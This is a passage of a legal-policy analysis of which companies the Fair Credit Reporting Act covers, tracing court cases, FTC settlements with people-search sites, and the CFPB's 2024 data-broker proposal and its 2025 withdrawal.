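The amended *Zabriskie* opinion offers limited help to ordinary software companies. Fannie Mae had its own reason to run the program, as a potential buyer of the loans. A firm that scores job applicants for employers has no such separate transaction, and would have a harder time showing that it didn't intend its scores to influence hiring. The opinion also leaves open whether the firm or the employer does the evaluating, which matters for AI hiring tools such as Eightfold's.

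Courts can also narrow this part of the definition by misquoting it. In *Rivera v. Allstate* (2019), the Seventh Circuit remarked that nothing showed that a law firm that had investigated employee misconduct regularly assembled or evaluated "consumer credit information". NCLC points out that the court left out the next words, "or other information on consumers". The remark did not decide the case, and neither side had briefed the point. Taken literally, though, it would exclude most background check companies from the Act's coverage.

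### Which decisions count as eligibility

A company whose business is evaluating people may still fall outside the Act if its customers use the results for decisions the Act doesn't cover. The Retail Equation sells shops a risk score meant to identify fraudulent returns. In *Hayden v. The Retail Equation*, shoppers alleged that twelve retailers gave it data such as purchase histories and identity card details, and that it combined these with information from social media.

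In 2022 a federal trial judge in California dismissed the claim under the Act, according to Inside Class Actions, a blog by the law firm Covington. The judge found that the score had no bearing on eligibility for credit, and that the shops were not extending credit because they were not letting anyone put off a payment. The Retail Equation describes itself as a consumer reporting agency that produces consumer reports, but that didn't change the result. So a company's label doesn't settle whether the Act covers it, and neither does a disclaimer. The judge did allow a claim for invasion of privacy to continue.

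Eligibility could have been read more broadly, because a customer who returns a coat to a shop arguably initiates a transaction, which could bring in the Act's clause on a "legitimate business need". Courts have struggled for decades to decide how far this clause reaches. In *Ippolito*, the Seventh Circuit declined to read an older version of it literally, because almost any report on an individual involves some business transaction, and the specific references to credit, insurance and employment would have become pointless. The judges limited the clause to eligibility for personal credit or insurance, employment and licensing. They relied on a 1970 statement by Representative Sullivan, one of the Act's sponsors, that the Act did not apply to reports for business, commercial or professional purposes.

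In 1996, the D.C. Circuit instead accepted the FTC's view that the clause requires the consumer to have started the transaction, which excluded catalogs and other marketing without limiting the clause to a short list of benefits. Congress has since written that requirement into the Act. Returning a coat might meet this test but would fail the one in *Ippolito*.

Someone wrongly scored as a fraud and denied a refund may lose more money than someone refused a small store card, but only the second person clearly has the right under the Act to see the report and correct it. A function-based definition that lists types of decisions will always leave some out, and a company can build a business around scoring people for those decisions.

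### Whether another law can take a company out

Even a company that fits the definition may argue that some other law protects it. Public Data runs a website that sells access to criminal, court, driving and voting records. The people who sued it say that the site sells 50 million searches and reports a year, and that the company knows some buyers are checking job applicants or people's creditworthiness. When Robert McBride, one of the plaintiffs, applied for a job, the employer bought a report on him. The report listed criminal charges but did not show that prosecutors had dropped several of them, and he did not get the job.

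Public Data relied on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The records came from courts and government offices, so the trial judge dismissed every claim. This defense would have worked even if Public Data were a consumer reporting agency. The FTC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and 21 states supported the plaintiffs' appeal.

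In *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data, L.P.* (2022), the Fourth Circuit took the plaintiffs' allegations as true and reversed the lower court's decision. It held that section 230 protects a website only from claims that would make it liable for spreading improper content to third parties. Section 230 therefore did not apply to the claim that Public Data had refused to give people their own files, because sending people information about themselves isn't publishing. It also did not apply to the claim that Public Data had sold reports to employers without getting the certifications the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires, because that claim had nothing to do with improper content.

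The judges did not decide whether the two claims about accuracy treated Public Data as a publisher, because the company had allegedly created the errors itself by removing the outcomes of the charges and substituting its own summaries. This went beyond editing what others had provided, and the judges compared it to cutting letters out of a magazine to make a ransom note.

The judges did not decide whether Public Data is a consumer reporting agency, and their ruling leaves section 230 available to some sellers. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Fourth Circuit Addresses Whether the CDA Bars Fair Credit Reporting Act Claims* calls the ruling the first appeals court decision on the issue and concludes that protection depends on how a site presents other people's data. A site that copies court records exactly has a better defense against claims about errors than a company that sells summaries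 or scores, because that company wrote the summary or score itself.

Supporters of section 230 thought the judges had gone too far. *Fourth Circuit Takes a Wrecking Ball to Zeran and Section 230* (2022), a law professor's post on Eric Goldman's blog, accused them of overwriting core parts of *Zeran v. America Online*, the 1997 decision that gave websites broad protection. Public Data's lawyer had also argued at the hearing that if the plaintiffs could get around section 230 by calling their claims a matter of conduct, lawmakers could impose all kinds of harsh rules on websites in the same way. The credit reporting industry's trade association, CDIA, passed his argument on to its members.

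Trans Union argued that the ban on selling its marketing lists violated its constitutional right to free speech. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument in 2001, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2002, over a dissent that Justice O'Connor joined.

### Fair notice and control of the evidence

The best argument for looking at the seller's intent is that a company should know whether the Act applies before it sells anything. Thomson Reuters can't watch what a subscriber does after each of 100,000 daily searches. If a customer's misuse were enough, one dishonest employer could bring the whole platform under the Act. Business lawyers welcomed the predictability. Allen Matkins, a law firm, described the January *Zabriskie* opinions as a guide for lenders who want to avoid "inadvertent designation" as agencies. Companies outside the Act may still be subject to other laws. Thomson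 Reuters accepts that federal privacy laws on financial and driver's license data apply to CLEAR.

But fair notice does not require a test of specific intent. In 2001, the D.C. Circuit rejected Trans Union's argument that the Act was unconstitutionally vague. The judges said that businesses can be expected to study the laws that govern them, and that Trans Union could have asked the FTC for an advisory opinion. The FTC's rules protect a company that relies on such an opinion in good faith and stops the conduct it covers if the FTC withdraws it. A test based on what a reasonable seller would expect its customers to do would also give notice, and would be harder to avoid with paperwork. Paragraph (d) already contains the words "expected to be used", but under *Kidd* a court reaches them only after it finds that the seller had the purpose required by paragraph (f).

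Consumer lawyers object that the seller produces most of the evidence about its own intent. NCLC predicted that companies would respond to the 2019 decisions with disclaimers, contract terms and "other show measures". But the *Kidd* judges required a company's conduct as a whole to support its stated intent, and Thomson Reuters had done much more than print a disclaimer. Controls that actually keep unregulated data out of hiring decisions also serve one of the Act's aims.

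The record makes it hard to tell how well the controls worked. The 46 cases were only those that somebody reported, as the Second Circuit acknowledged in a footnote, and Thomson Reuters itself decided which of them were misuse. Most people are unlikely to discover that an employer searched for them on CLEAR, because employers don't have to notify them about information from companies outside the Act. McBride saw Public Data's report on him only after he sued the employer that had turned him down. We would expect one reported misuse in three million searches if misuse were rare, but we might also see that rate if misuse were fairly common and the victims didn't know.

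Kidd did not dispute the company's account of its controls, and the judges ruled without a trial because no reasonable juror could have found against Thomson Reuters on that record. A plaintiff who had checked a sample of searches and found that many employers were screening applicants would have a much stronger case. To get that evidence, a plaintiff must first find out that a report existed, then keep a lawsuit going long enough to demand the company's records.

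## How companies stay outside the credit reporting law, and the enforcement record

A company that sells information about people is a consumer reporting agency only if it intends to supply consumer reports, so the easiest way to stay outside the Fair Credit Reporting Act is to state a different intent. Many sellers forbid customers, on their websites or in their contracts, to use the product for hiring, lending, insurance or renting. The seller can then argue that it does not act "for the purpose of" supplying consumer reports under paragraph (f), and that the information is not "expected to be used" for those decisions under paragraph (d), because it expects customers to keep their promises. The company usually still meets the rest of the definition, because it continues to assemble information about people's character or mode of living and charge for it.

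A disclaimer doesn't stop customers from making the decisions it rules out. Wu, Mancini and colleagues (2023), lawyers at NCLC who wanted the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) to interpret the Act more broadly, give the example of Accurint, a database that LexisNexis sells to more than 3,000 government agencies under a disclaimer. In fiscal year 2018 the Social Security Administration began using it widely to look for undeclared real estate owned by people on Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for poor people who are elderly or disabled. Accurint would list a property in a person's report even if only the first and last names matched, and some people lost their benefits over property they didn't own.

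The Administration and LexisNexis argued that the reports were not consumer reports because the Administration's manual told staff to treat a match only as a lead. FTC staff had rejected a similar argument in 1993, when they advised that a fraud database was a consumer report even if lenders used it only as a "checkpoint". NCLC found that some Administration staff had cut off payments without checking any further. The Administration added verification steps to its manual after NCLC published its findings.

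### Separate product lines

Equifax, Experian and TransUnion can't plausibly deny being consumer reporting agencies, because they sell credit reports under the Act. They also sell products for marketing, fraud prevention and tracing people that they treat as outside the Act. Paragraph (d) covers data "collected" for credit reports even when it is sold for another use, so a bureau has to get the data for these products elsewhere or change it so that it no longer describes an individual.

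Experian's marketing database, ConsumerView, has thousands of attributes on more than 300 million people. In *Tailford v. Experian*, the plaintiffs alleged that some of the data came from Experian's credit reporting database and that Experian should have disclosed it to people who asked for their files. The Ninth Circuit ruled for Experian in 2022, holding that the credit data in ConsumerView consisted of aggregate figures for zip codes and did not describe any individual. It also held that marketers who used the data to choose whom to invite to apply for credit were not deciding anyone's eligibility.

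Wu and colleagues object that companies buy ConsumerView to target individuals, and that Experian advertises a permanent identifier for each person's record. They also cite the FTC staff's view that information without a name can be a consumer report if someone could reasonably link it to a person. The ruling makes sense for a zip code figure on its own, which reveals little about any one resident. It is harder to defend once a seller attaches the figure to a named person and a lender uses it to decide who hears about a loan, though a person left out could still apply.

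Equifax's CreditStyles Pro provides risk scores and other credit measures for much smaller areas: individual ZIP+4 codes, each of which may cover a single block or building. Equifax advertises the product as not subject to the Act and recommends it for managing existing accounts as well as for finding new customers.

TransUnion sells TLOxp, a platform for investigators, debt collectors and others, through a separate subsidiary. Customers can order TransUnion credit reports on it, but according to the fine print, the subsidiary is not a consumer reporting agency and only passes the reports along. Wu and colleagues think the subsidiary is at least a reseller, which is a kind of consumer reporting agency with its own duties under the Act.

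Other sellers have argued that their reports are about something other than a person. In 2012, the Third Circuit rejected a claim that a company had willfully violated the Act, because the company could reasonably believe that the Act didn't cover its reports on properties and their current owners. The court didn't decide whether the company was right. In 2023, an Arizona trial court held that LexisNexis was not a consumer reporting agency when it supplied raw bankruptcy records, partly because Equifax had matched them to people.

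A vendor can also avoid gathering its own data by scoring its client's customers from the client's records. The Illinois utility Commonwealth Edison has the firm Total Solution Inc. score each residential customer every month on how likely they are to pay on time. Customers with overdue bills and poor scores move faster toward disconnection. Most of what goes into the score is the utility's information about its own dealings with the customer, which falls under the exclusion for "transactions or experiences". Wu and colleagues suggest that the score itself is new information from a third party and could be a consumer report. The same question arises for any company that runs a model on its client's data.

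Companies outside the Act lose its protection from state law, but credit bureaus can still be exempt from state privacy laws. Kraczon and Sherman (2025), in *Unbridled and Underregulated*, counted 19 states with general privacy laws, all of which exempt data that the Act regulates. Fourteen of them also exempt any company with some business under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a 1999 law on financial privacy that covers credit bureaus. In those states, a bureau's marketing database can be exempt from the state privacy law because a credit bureau owns it, even when the way customers use it keeps it outside the credit reporting law.

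### Identity data from credit files

A credit header is the part of a credit file that identifies the person. It typically includes their name, current and former addresses, date of birth and Social Security number. Bureaus sell this information separately to companies that trace people or check identities.

Sellers of credit headers argue that identifying details don't bear on any of the seven characteristics in paragraph (d). Information must meet both conditions to be a consumer report, so if the sellers are right, these details don't qualify even though a bureau collected them for credit reports. The FTC's treatment of telephone directories and of Trans Union's bare lists of names and addresses supports their argument.

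But a header contains more than a telephone directory does. A list of former addresses shows how often someone moves, which arguably bears on their mode of living. The Act also lets agencies give government bodies a person's name, addresses and employers without the usual permissible purpose. Congress would have had little need for that provision if it thought the Act left such details unregulated, though it may only have wanted to remove doubt.

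The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act limits how bureaus share headers, with broad exceptions, including one for preventing fraud. Kraczon and Sherman point out that the only substantive right it gives people is to opt out of some sharing, so it doesn't let them dispute mistakes. In 2022, NCLC asked the CFPB to declare that headers from credit files are consumer reports. In 2025, the CFPB dropped a proposal to cover them.

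### The FTC's cases against sellers

In February 2012, FTC staff sent warning letters to companies that sold background check apps. The FTC's *FCRA & Mobile Apps* (2012), a blog post for businesses, said the Fair Credit Reporting Act would apply, "disclaimer or not", if a company had reason to believe people used its app for covered purposes. The FTC has since settled four cases with companies that sold background information to the public while disclaiming the Act or not complying with it.

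Spokeo, a California company, combined data from social networks, data brokers and hundreds of other sources into profiles of people. A profile might include someone's address, marital status, hobbies, ethnicity, religion and photographs. In 2010 Spokeo changed its terms of service to say that it was not a consumer reporting agency and that customers could not use its profiles for purposes the Act covers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction and Other Relief* (2012), filed on the FTC's behalf, contrasted those terms with how Spokeo had sold the profiles since 2008. Spokeo had bought thousands of advertising keywords, including some about screening job applicants. Its home page had a tab for recruiters, and the company urged them to "Explore Beyond the Resume". After changing the terms, Spokeo let existing customers keep their access, including people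 who might have signed up through its page for human resources staff.

Spokeo paid $800,000 in what the FTC called its first case about the sale of internet and social media data for job screening. Spokeo's founder, Harrison Tang, wrote in reply that the company had never intended to be a consumer reporting agency and called it "a technology company organizing people-related data in innovative ways" (quoted in Verdict's *The Spokeo Lawsuit and the Perils of the New People Finder Companies*, 2014).

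Filiquarian Publishing sold 99-cent phone apps that let users search criminal records in a given state or county. Its disclaimers, more explicit than Spokeo's, said that the apps did not comply with the Act and were not for screening people for jobs, insurance or credit, and that anyone who used them that way was solely responsible. But an advertisement for the Texas app asked, "Are you hiring somebody", and recommended the app for checking whether the person had a record. The FTC argued that the company had advertised the reports for hiring and expected that use. The FTC's *Background screening reports and the FCRA* (2013) warned other sellers that a disclaimer would not change their status under the Act either. The settlement barred future violations, and the FTC announced no fine.

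Instant Checkmate ran a website where anyone could search for a person's addresses, arrests, convictions, marriages and divorces. It invited landlords to "check out tenants before they rent" and advertised its checks to employers filling positions of trust. The FTC relied on this marketing when it announced a $525,000 penalty in April 2014, and its announcement did not mention a disclaimer.

The FTC sued Instant Checkmate again in September 2023, together with TruthFinder, a similar website under the same ownership. Both sold unlimited searches for about $30 a month. The FTC alleged that, despite disclaimers on the websites, both companies were consumer reporting agencies because they marketed their reports for screening workers and tenants. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Other Equitable Relief, and Civil Penalties* lists search keywords the companies had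 bought since at least January 2017, including "nanny background check", "best background check for landlords" and even "consumer reporting agency background check". It also describes customers who had emailed and phoned to say that they were screening employees or tenants, and in many cases the companies let them keep their subscriptions and buy new ones.

Neither website company had any employees, and sister companies did the work. The FTC treated all five companies in the group as a single enterprise, so each was liable for everything. They agreed to pay $5.8 million and must regularly review whether they are operating as consumer reporting agencies. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) made the settlement binding that October.

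### How far the cases go

Four cases in eleven years is a small number for an industry with so many sellers, and two of them involved the same website. The 2023 case was only the FTC's second filing under the Act that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Fines Background Checkers for Inaccurate, Free Reports* (2023). All four cases settled, so no judge ruled on whether the companies were consumer reporting agencies. The FTC needs only "reason to believe" that a company broke the law to bring a case, which is a lower standard than proof.

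In every case the company had also advertised to employers or landlords. The settlements are therefore good evidence that a disclaimer won't protect a company from the FTC if its marketing contradicts the disclaimer. They are much weaker evidence about a company that advertises carefully and only suspects that some customers ignore its terms. The 2023 complaint comes closest to that situation because it relied partly on what customers had told the companies, but it also relied on the keywords.

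The FTC was slow to act, even though much of the evidence was public. It sued Spokeo about four years after the company began selling to recruiters. MediaPost's *Mobile Developer Settles With FTC Over Background-Check App* reports that Filiquarian sold its apps from 2010 to May 2012, so that case came two to three years after sales began. The second Instant Checkmate case came more than six and a half years after the earliest keyword purchases it covered, even though the FTC already had an order against the company for similar conduct.

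TruthFinder's net revenue averaged about $120 million a year from 2017 to 2020, and Instant Checkmate's about $75 million. Their $5.8 million penalty was about 3% of their combined revenue for one year. The law allowed up to $4,705 for each knowing violation, so the penalty equaled the maximum for about 1,230 violations. TruthFinder alone averaged 523,000 subscribers a month. Filiquarian's app sold nearly 7,000 copies, which would have brought in less than $7,000 before the app stores took their share.

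A penalty also has to outweigh what a company gains by staying outside the Act. A consumer reporting agency can't sell reports to people who are just curious about a neighbor or a date, so a people-search website that treated all its reports as consumer reports would have to turn away many of its customers. The $525,000 penalty in 2014 evidently wasn't large enough, since the FTC found the same kind of keywords in use a few years later. Larger fines can be hard to collect. On the day it announced the first Instant Checkmate settlement, the FTC suspended all but $60,000 of a $1 million penalty against another background check company, InfoTrack, because the company and its owner couldn't pay.

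The cases can't show how often companies successfully evade the Act, because those companies don't face cases. They overrepresent companies that openly advertised for covered uses, since anyone can see a "recruiters" tab. If a seller doesn't publicly mention hiring, the lack of a case against it could mean that it is evading the Act or that its customers follow the rules.

Regulators can get better evidence by posing as customers. In 2013 FTC staff did this and found ten companies willing to sell information about people without complying with the Act. The FTC sent them warning letters. A test like this doesn't depend on victims finding out about violations, and it could also measure how common the problem is if staff chose the companies at random.

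### Private lawsuits

Private plaintiffs have done more than the FTC to settle what the definition means, and they have won changes in how companies do business. In *Berry v. LexisNexis*, plaintiffs alleged that LexisNexis treated Accurint as outside the Act while knowing that many customers used it for covered purposes. A 2013 settlement required the company to treat certain uses of Accurint as covered, but only until June 30, 2020.

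Two Supreme Court decisions have made these suits harder to bring in federal court. Thomas Robins sued Spokeo over a profile that falsely described him as wealthy, married and holding a graduate degree when he was out of work. The trial court dismissed his case because he had shown no injury, then let an amended version proceed in May 2011, as Hunton Andrews Kurth's *FCRA Claim Against Spokeo Allowed to Proceed* describes, and later reversed that decision. In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must have suffered a concrete harm, not just a violation of the Act, and suggested that a wrong zip code would rarely cause one. It sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit, which decided in 2017 that errors about a job seeker's education and finances were serious enough. By then Robins had spent about seven years establishing his right to sue, without a final ruling on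 whether Spokeo was a consumer reporting agency.

*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) applied the rule to a class action. TransUnion had marked people's credit files as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers by comparing only first and last names. Sergio Ramirez learned of the mistake when a car dealer refused to sell to him. A jury awarded more than $60 million to a class of 8,185 people. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that only the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to potential creditors could sue over the inaccurate marks. The other 6,332 had the same false information in their files, but TransUnion had not sent their reports to potential creditors.

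TransUnion did not deny being a consumer reporting agency, but *Ramirez* also matters to companies that do. The Act's fixed payments are a serious threat to a people-search website that never checks its records for accuracy. After *Ramirez*, people with errors in their files need to show that a buyer saw the errors or that they suffered some other concrete harm. This shrinks the class and the potential payout, so lawyers have less reason to take the case. The plaintiffs may also need the seller's own records to learn who bought what.

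Plaintiffs can still sue in state courts, because the Act allows suits there and the federal rule on injury doesn't bind those courts. Justice Thomas, who dissented in *Ramirez*, thought the decision might send such cases to state courts and prove a hollow victory for TransUnion. Suing in state court helps plaintiffs less in states with similar injury rules.

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Federal officials have said that enforcing the Act is a priority. According to *Compliance Steps To Take As FCRA Enforcement Widens* (Pozza, Scott and Barlow, 2025), Christopher Mufarrige, the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, named it in September 2025 among the laws the agency would enforce. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak had called earlier that year for "robustly enforcing" it. An internal CFPB memo listed as a priority the information that lenders and other businesses supply to credit bureaus,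 which concerns companies already inside the credit reporting system.

In June 2026, Amazon agreed to pay $2.25 million to settle an FTC case under the Act (Washenko, 2026, *Amazon will pay $2.25 million to settle FTC identity theft case*). The case was about identity theft and offers little guidance on when a data seller becomes a consumer reporting agency.

In August 2026 Equifax agreed to pay $100 million to settle a private class action over a coding error that had produced wrong credit scores for three weeks in 2022. That is about seventeen times what the FTC got from TruthFinder and Instant Checkmate. *Atlanta’s Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores* (Manins, 2026) reports that lawyers called it by far the largest class settlement under the Act. It covers about 4 million people, an average of roughly $25 each before any deduction for lawyers' fees. So *Ramirez* hasn't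 ended large class actions against companies that the Act clearly covers.

The FTC and the CFPB both say they will focus on cases with demonstrable harm to consumers. That favors cases like Equifax's, where a company admits an error and its records show whom it affected. The victims of a seller that operates outside the Act are harder to find, and unless investigators look for them, the agencies will tend to miss the companies whose coverage is in doubt.

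## How regulators have widened and narrowed the credit reporting law

The Fair Credit Reporting Act's definition of a consumer reporting agency, in paragraph (f), has kept its 1970 wording, but the set of companies it covers has changed. Congress has amended the surrounding provisions, agencies have changed how they interpret the definition, and the industry has found new ways to collect and sell information about people. New interpretations and business models change who is covered without changing the text. This perimeter drift is harder to see than an amendment, which is slow and public.

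### Amendments and a changing industry

Congress made the main amendments in 1996 and 2003. They changed the exclusions for affiliates and workplace investigators and imposed duties on businesses that supply data to the bureaus. These changes took years, and some of the language adopted in 1996 was already in a bill that a Senate committee reported on in 1993.

Meanwhile, the industry changed without any vote. In 1969 Senator Proxmire told the Senate that the credit bureaus' trade association had more than 2,200 members, which served 400,000 creditors and issued 97 million reports in 1967. Those bureaus mostly got their information from creditors and sold it back to creditors, so a definition based on purpose covered most companies that sold information about people's finances.

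Today people reveal much the same facts through apps, websites and loyalty cards, and data brokers can sell estimates of someone's income without dealing with a lender. According to the CFPB's proposed rule *Protecting Americans From Harmful Data Broker Practices (Regulation V)* (2024), researchers with funding from the U.S. Military Academy bought the income, net worth and credit ratings of named service members with almost no vetting. A seller that collects such figures only for advertisers can argue that the Act doesn't apply to it.

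### The Federal Trade Commission's readings

For most of the Act's history, the FTC had no general power to write rules under it. It explained its views in staff letters, in decisions against particular companies and, in 1990, in a commentary on the whole Act. In July 2011 the staff published a summary of forty years of interpretations, and the FTC withdrew the commentary. Amendments to the Act had made parts of the commentary obsolete, but much of the older interpretation survived. For instance, the staff's view of when a consumer has initiated a transaction goes back to a 1990 comment.

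In its 2000 decision against Trans Union, the FTC considered whether each of the identifying details at the top of a credit file was consumer report information under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. It found that age was, because lenders considered it and state laws restrict contracts with minors. Names, telephone numbers and Social Security numbers were not, because no evidence tied them to any of the seven characteristics listed in the Act. An address might bear on creditworthiness, but the evidence didn't show that lenders used it to decide eligibility.

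The same year, the FTC limited the sale of these details through a separate rule, its privacy rule under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. Banks may send customer data to a bureau for credit reporting without letting customers opt out. The FTC said that a bureau could not pass on data it received this way to marketers or people-finding services that had no permissible purpose, but could sell the same details if it got them another way. An outsider could hardly check how a bureau had obtained an address, and so could hardly tell whether the bureau was allowed to sell it.

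Congress transferred most rulemaking power under the Act to the CFPB in 2010, but for more than a decade the CFPB did not use it on the definitions of "consumer report" and "consumer reporting agency".

### Circular 2024-06 on scores for workers

In January 2024 the CFPB issued opinions on background checks and on people's access to their files, which dealt with the duties of companies already under the Act. That November it published Circular 2024-06 on products whose status was less clear, namely the background dossiers and algorithmic scores that employers buy for hiring, promotion and other employment decisions. The CFPB uses circulars to tell other agencies that enforce consumer finance law how it reads that law. In this one, it warned that the Act could apply to these products, including tracking tools and AI services.

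In *AI and Other Decision-Making Tools* (National Law Review, 2024), the law firm Jackson Lewis considered which vendors this would make consumer reporting agencies. It thought a vendor might be one if its software compares a worker's sales with public information about consumers, but not if the software only summarizes the employer's own sales figures, because the Act excludes information about dealings between a person and whoever makes the report. The firm also advised employers to consider what data the vendor had trained its model on, even if each report draws only on the employer's records.

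The first of those answers may not hold, because the exclusion protects whoever dealt with the worker. That is the employer, but here the vendor produces the report. Jackson Lewis also suggested that a vendor may lack the intent the Second Circuit requires if its tool only drafts reviews for managers to edit. That is plausible for software that tidies up a manager's notes. It is less plausible for a score, because a manager can ignore a score but has no obvious way to edit it.

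Employment decisions have been in the Act from the start, so the CFPB was applying an old category to a new product.

### The proposal on data brokers

A month later, on December 13, 2024, the CFPB went much further. It proposed to write the two definitions into its regulations for the first time and to interpret them in ways that would cover many data brokers.

Much of the proposal concerned the phrase "used or expected to be used". The CFPB noted that the phrase could describe either a particular report or the information in it, and that it leaves unclear whose use or expectations count and whether an expectation must be real or only reasonable. Courts had mostly asked what a particular buyer did, or was likely to do, with a particular report. The CFPB proposed applying the phrase to the information instead, because the same clause also contains the word "collected", and consumer reporting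 agencies collect information, not reports.

Under the proposed reading of "used", any recipient's use would count, even if the recipient got the data third-hand. The seller's precautions would make no difference, whereas FTC staff had excused sellers who took reasonable steps and could not have anticipated the use. In the CFPB's example, a company collects people's travel preferences and sells them for marketing. If the buyer used them to decide whether to lend to someone, the information would become a consumer report. The seller would then become a consumer reporting agency if it met the rest of the definition, even though it thought it was selling marketing data. Lindsey Kidd had made much the same argument against Thomson Reuters, and the Second Circuit had rejected it.

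The CFPB proposed two tests for "expected to be used", and information would need to meet only one. Information would meet the first if the seller expects, or should expect, some recipient to use it for a decision the Act covers, so a seller could not protect itself by not asking how buyers will use it. The CFPB listed facts that might matter, such as whether the seller screens buyers and audits what they do.

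Under the second test, four kinds of information would count as "expected to be used" for eligibility regardless of the buyer or the purpose of the sale: credit history, credit score, debt payments, and income or financial tier. The CFPB reasoned that lenders typically rely on this information, so anyone selling it should expect that someone in the market will use it that way. It cited the scoring company FICO, which says that 90 percent of lending decisions involve its scores. A list of people with incomes below some figure would be covered even if it gave no one's exact income. Criminal records, evictions and employment history would be covered only if they met the first test.

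This would have made the Act's coverage depend on the type of data rather than the seller's purpose. An inspector could have looked at the columns in a seller's database and largely determined whether the Act applied. But the test would also have covered sellers whose data is never used in loan decisions.

A company that sold Dana Ortiz's file only to advertisers is outside the Act now. The proposal would have made it a consumer reporting agency because the file contains her estimated income and two late payments. The company could no longer have sold the file to a furniture retailer choosing where to send catalogs, and Ortiz could have seen the file and disputed the eviction lawsuit that wasn't hers. The company might have escaped the second test by deleting the income and payment fields and selling her purchases and address history, from which a buyer can guess a good deal about her income.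 The CFPB expected buyers to look for substitute data but thought some substitutes would work less well.

The proposal also defined "assembling or evaluating" broadly enough to include retaining data, checking that a date of birth is in the right format, and changing two-digit years to four digits. A website that sorts criminal records by relevance would have been evaluating them. This definition would have made it hard for software suppliers to argue that they only provide a tool.

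For credit headers, the CFPB dropped the FTC's item-by-item approach. Names, ages, addresses, telephone numbers, email addresses and Social Security numbers would all have been consumer reports if a consumer reporting agency had collected them to prepare consumer reports. The CFPB argued that these details are themselves "personal characteristics" and can reveal other facts about a person. An email address can show where someone studied, and a missing Social Security number can suggest immigration status. It also argued that no one can use a credit report to make a decision without first matching it to a person. Most courts had ruled the other way, usually because they thought identifying details didn't bear on the seven characteristics. This part of the rule would not have covered contact details that a broker gathered elsewhere.

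The CFPB proposed three alternatives for data with the names removed. The strictest would have treated all such data as a consumer report, which would have cut off academic research and the CFPB's own panel of credit records, a sample of one person in fifty. The most lenient would have covered data that someone could reasonably link to a person. The CFPB's examples included information that identifies a person's ZIP+4 code, the level at which Equifax's CreditStyles Pro provides credit measures.

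### The estimates

The CFPB estimated that the rule would apply to 80,130 small organizations as existing or new consumer reporting agencies. It also expected the rule to give paperwork duties to 81,922 additional organizations and to add 7.1 million hours of paperwork a year. That averages about 87 hours a year for each additional organization, or about 60 if the total also covers the 37,296 organizations that already had paperwork duties and would have gained new ones.

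The CFPB's count of companies is rough, and the bureau said it might be too high. The bureau started from industry categories that might contain data brokers, then used census data on what businesses sell to estimate the share affected. The categories included newspaper publishers because some report selling internet advertising, though publishing news would not have made them agencies.

The CFPB did not put a dollar figure on what newly covered companies would spend on handling disputes, vetting buyers and defending lawsuits. Some small data brokers had told it that the costs might force them to close. The CFPB also could not put a value on the gain in privacy. As one measure of the harm, it cited Macromark, a mailing-list supplier that admitted that lists it had provided to fraudulent clients led to losses of at least $9.5 million.

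### Objections and support

The credit bureaus' trade association, CDIA, made the industry's legal case in a comment letter on April 2, 2025. It relied on *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision under which courts find the best reading of a statute themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable one. CDIA argued that courts had been interpreting these definitions for decades and that the CFPB had conceded that its reading differed from theirs (CDIA, 2025).

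CDIA also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorization from Congress for a rule of great economic or political significance. It cited an estimate that the data broker industry was worth $319 billion in 2021. CDIA considered the power the CFPB had relied on, a general one to carry out the Act's purposes and prevent evasion, too vague. The CFPB's best answer was that Congress had expressly given it power over evasion. In 2024, a federal appeals court had broadly interpreted similar words in a lending discrimination law. No court ever had to resolve the dispute.

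The sharpest disagreement was about intent. CDIA wrote that "only entities that want to be consumer reporting agencies are consumer reporting agencies". Taken literally, this goes beyond *Kidd*, which allows a jury to infer intent from what a company knows and tolerates, and CDIA acknowledged later in its letter that courts can infer intent from conduct. CDIA made a stronger point with PACER, the federal courts' online records service. PACER charges fees and holds bankruptcy filings that list people's incomes and debts, and lenders consult them. The proposed text seemed to cover PACER, but the CFPB said it would not, because applying the Act to government databases would produce absurd results. CDIA replied that PACER is outside the Act because its operators don't intend to supply consumer reports, and that the same reasoning protects private companies.

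CDIA said the CFPB could simply sue brokers who know that customers use their data for covered decisions. But the FTC has reached only a few settlements with such sellers, all of whom had advertised their data for covered uses, so there is little reason to expect this approach to work.

Consumer groups thought the rule would have only confirmed what the Act already covers. EPIC (2025) said it would have clarified that many brokers are consumer reporting agencies, and blamed the industry for scams, threats to national security and danger to survivors of domestic violence. NCLC's *Data Broker Abuses* emphasizes the rights people would gain over brokers' files and the ban on selling those files for marketing.

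Much of this depends on whether the Act is mainly about fair decisions or also about privacy in general. The Act's definitions center on eligibility decisions, and a swindler who buys a list called "Suffering Seniors" isn't making one. But the Act's stated purposes include respect for privacy, and its limits on who may buy a report protect people even when the information is accurate. The CFPB had a good argument based on the Act's purpose, but a weaker one based on its definitions.

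### May 2025

The CFPB withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, six months after publishing it in the Federal Register, in a notice that withdrew 67 guidance documents. The notice gives three reasons, none specific to the circular (Federal Register, 2025). First, the CFPB now wanted to issue guidance only when it was necessary and would reduce compliance costs. Second, it was cutting its enforcement back to what statutes require, partly because the FTC, the states and others had overlapping powers. Third, it thought no one could have relied heavily on documents that were not binding. It added that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final" and that it would keep reviewing the documents.

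In the notice, the CFPB did not criticize how the circular read the Act. NCLC's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) goes slightly too far in saying that the notice doesn't question the content of any of the documents, because the CFPB did criticize its own 2023 opinion on bank customers' requests for information.

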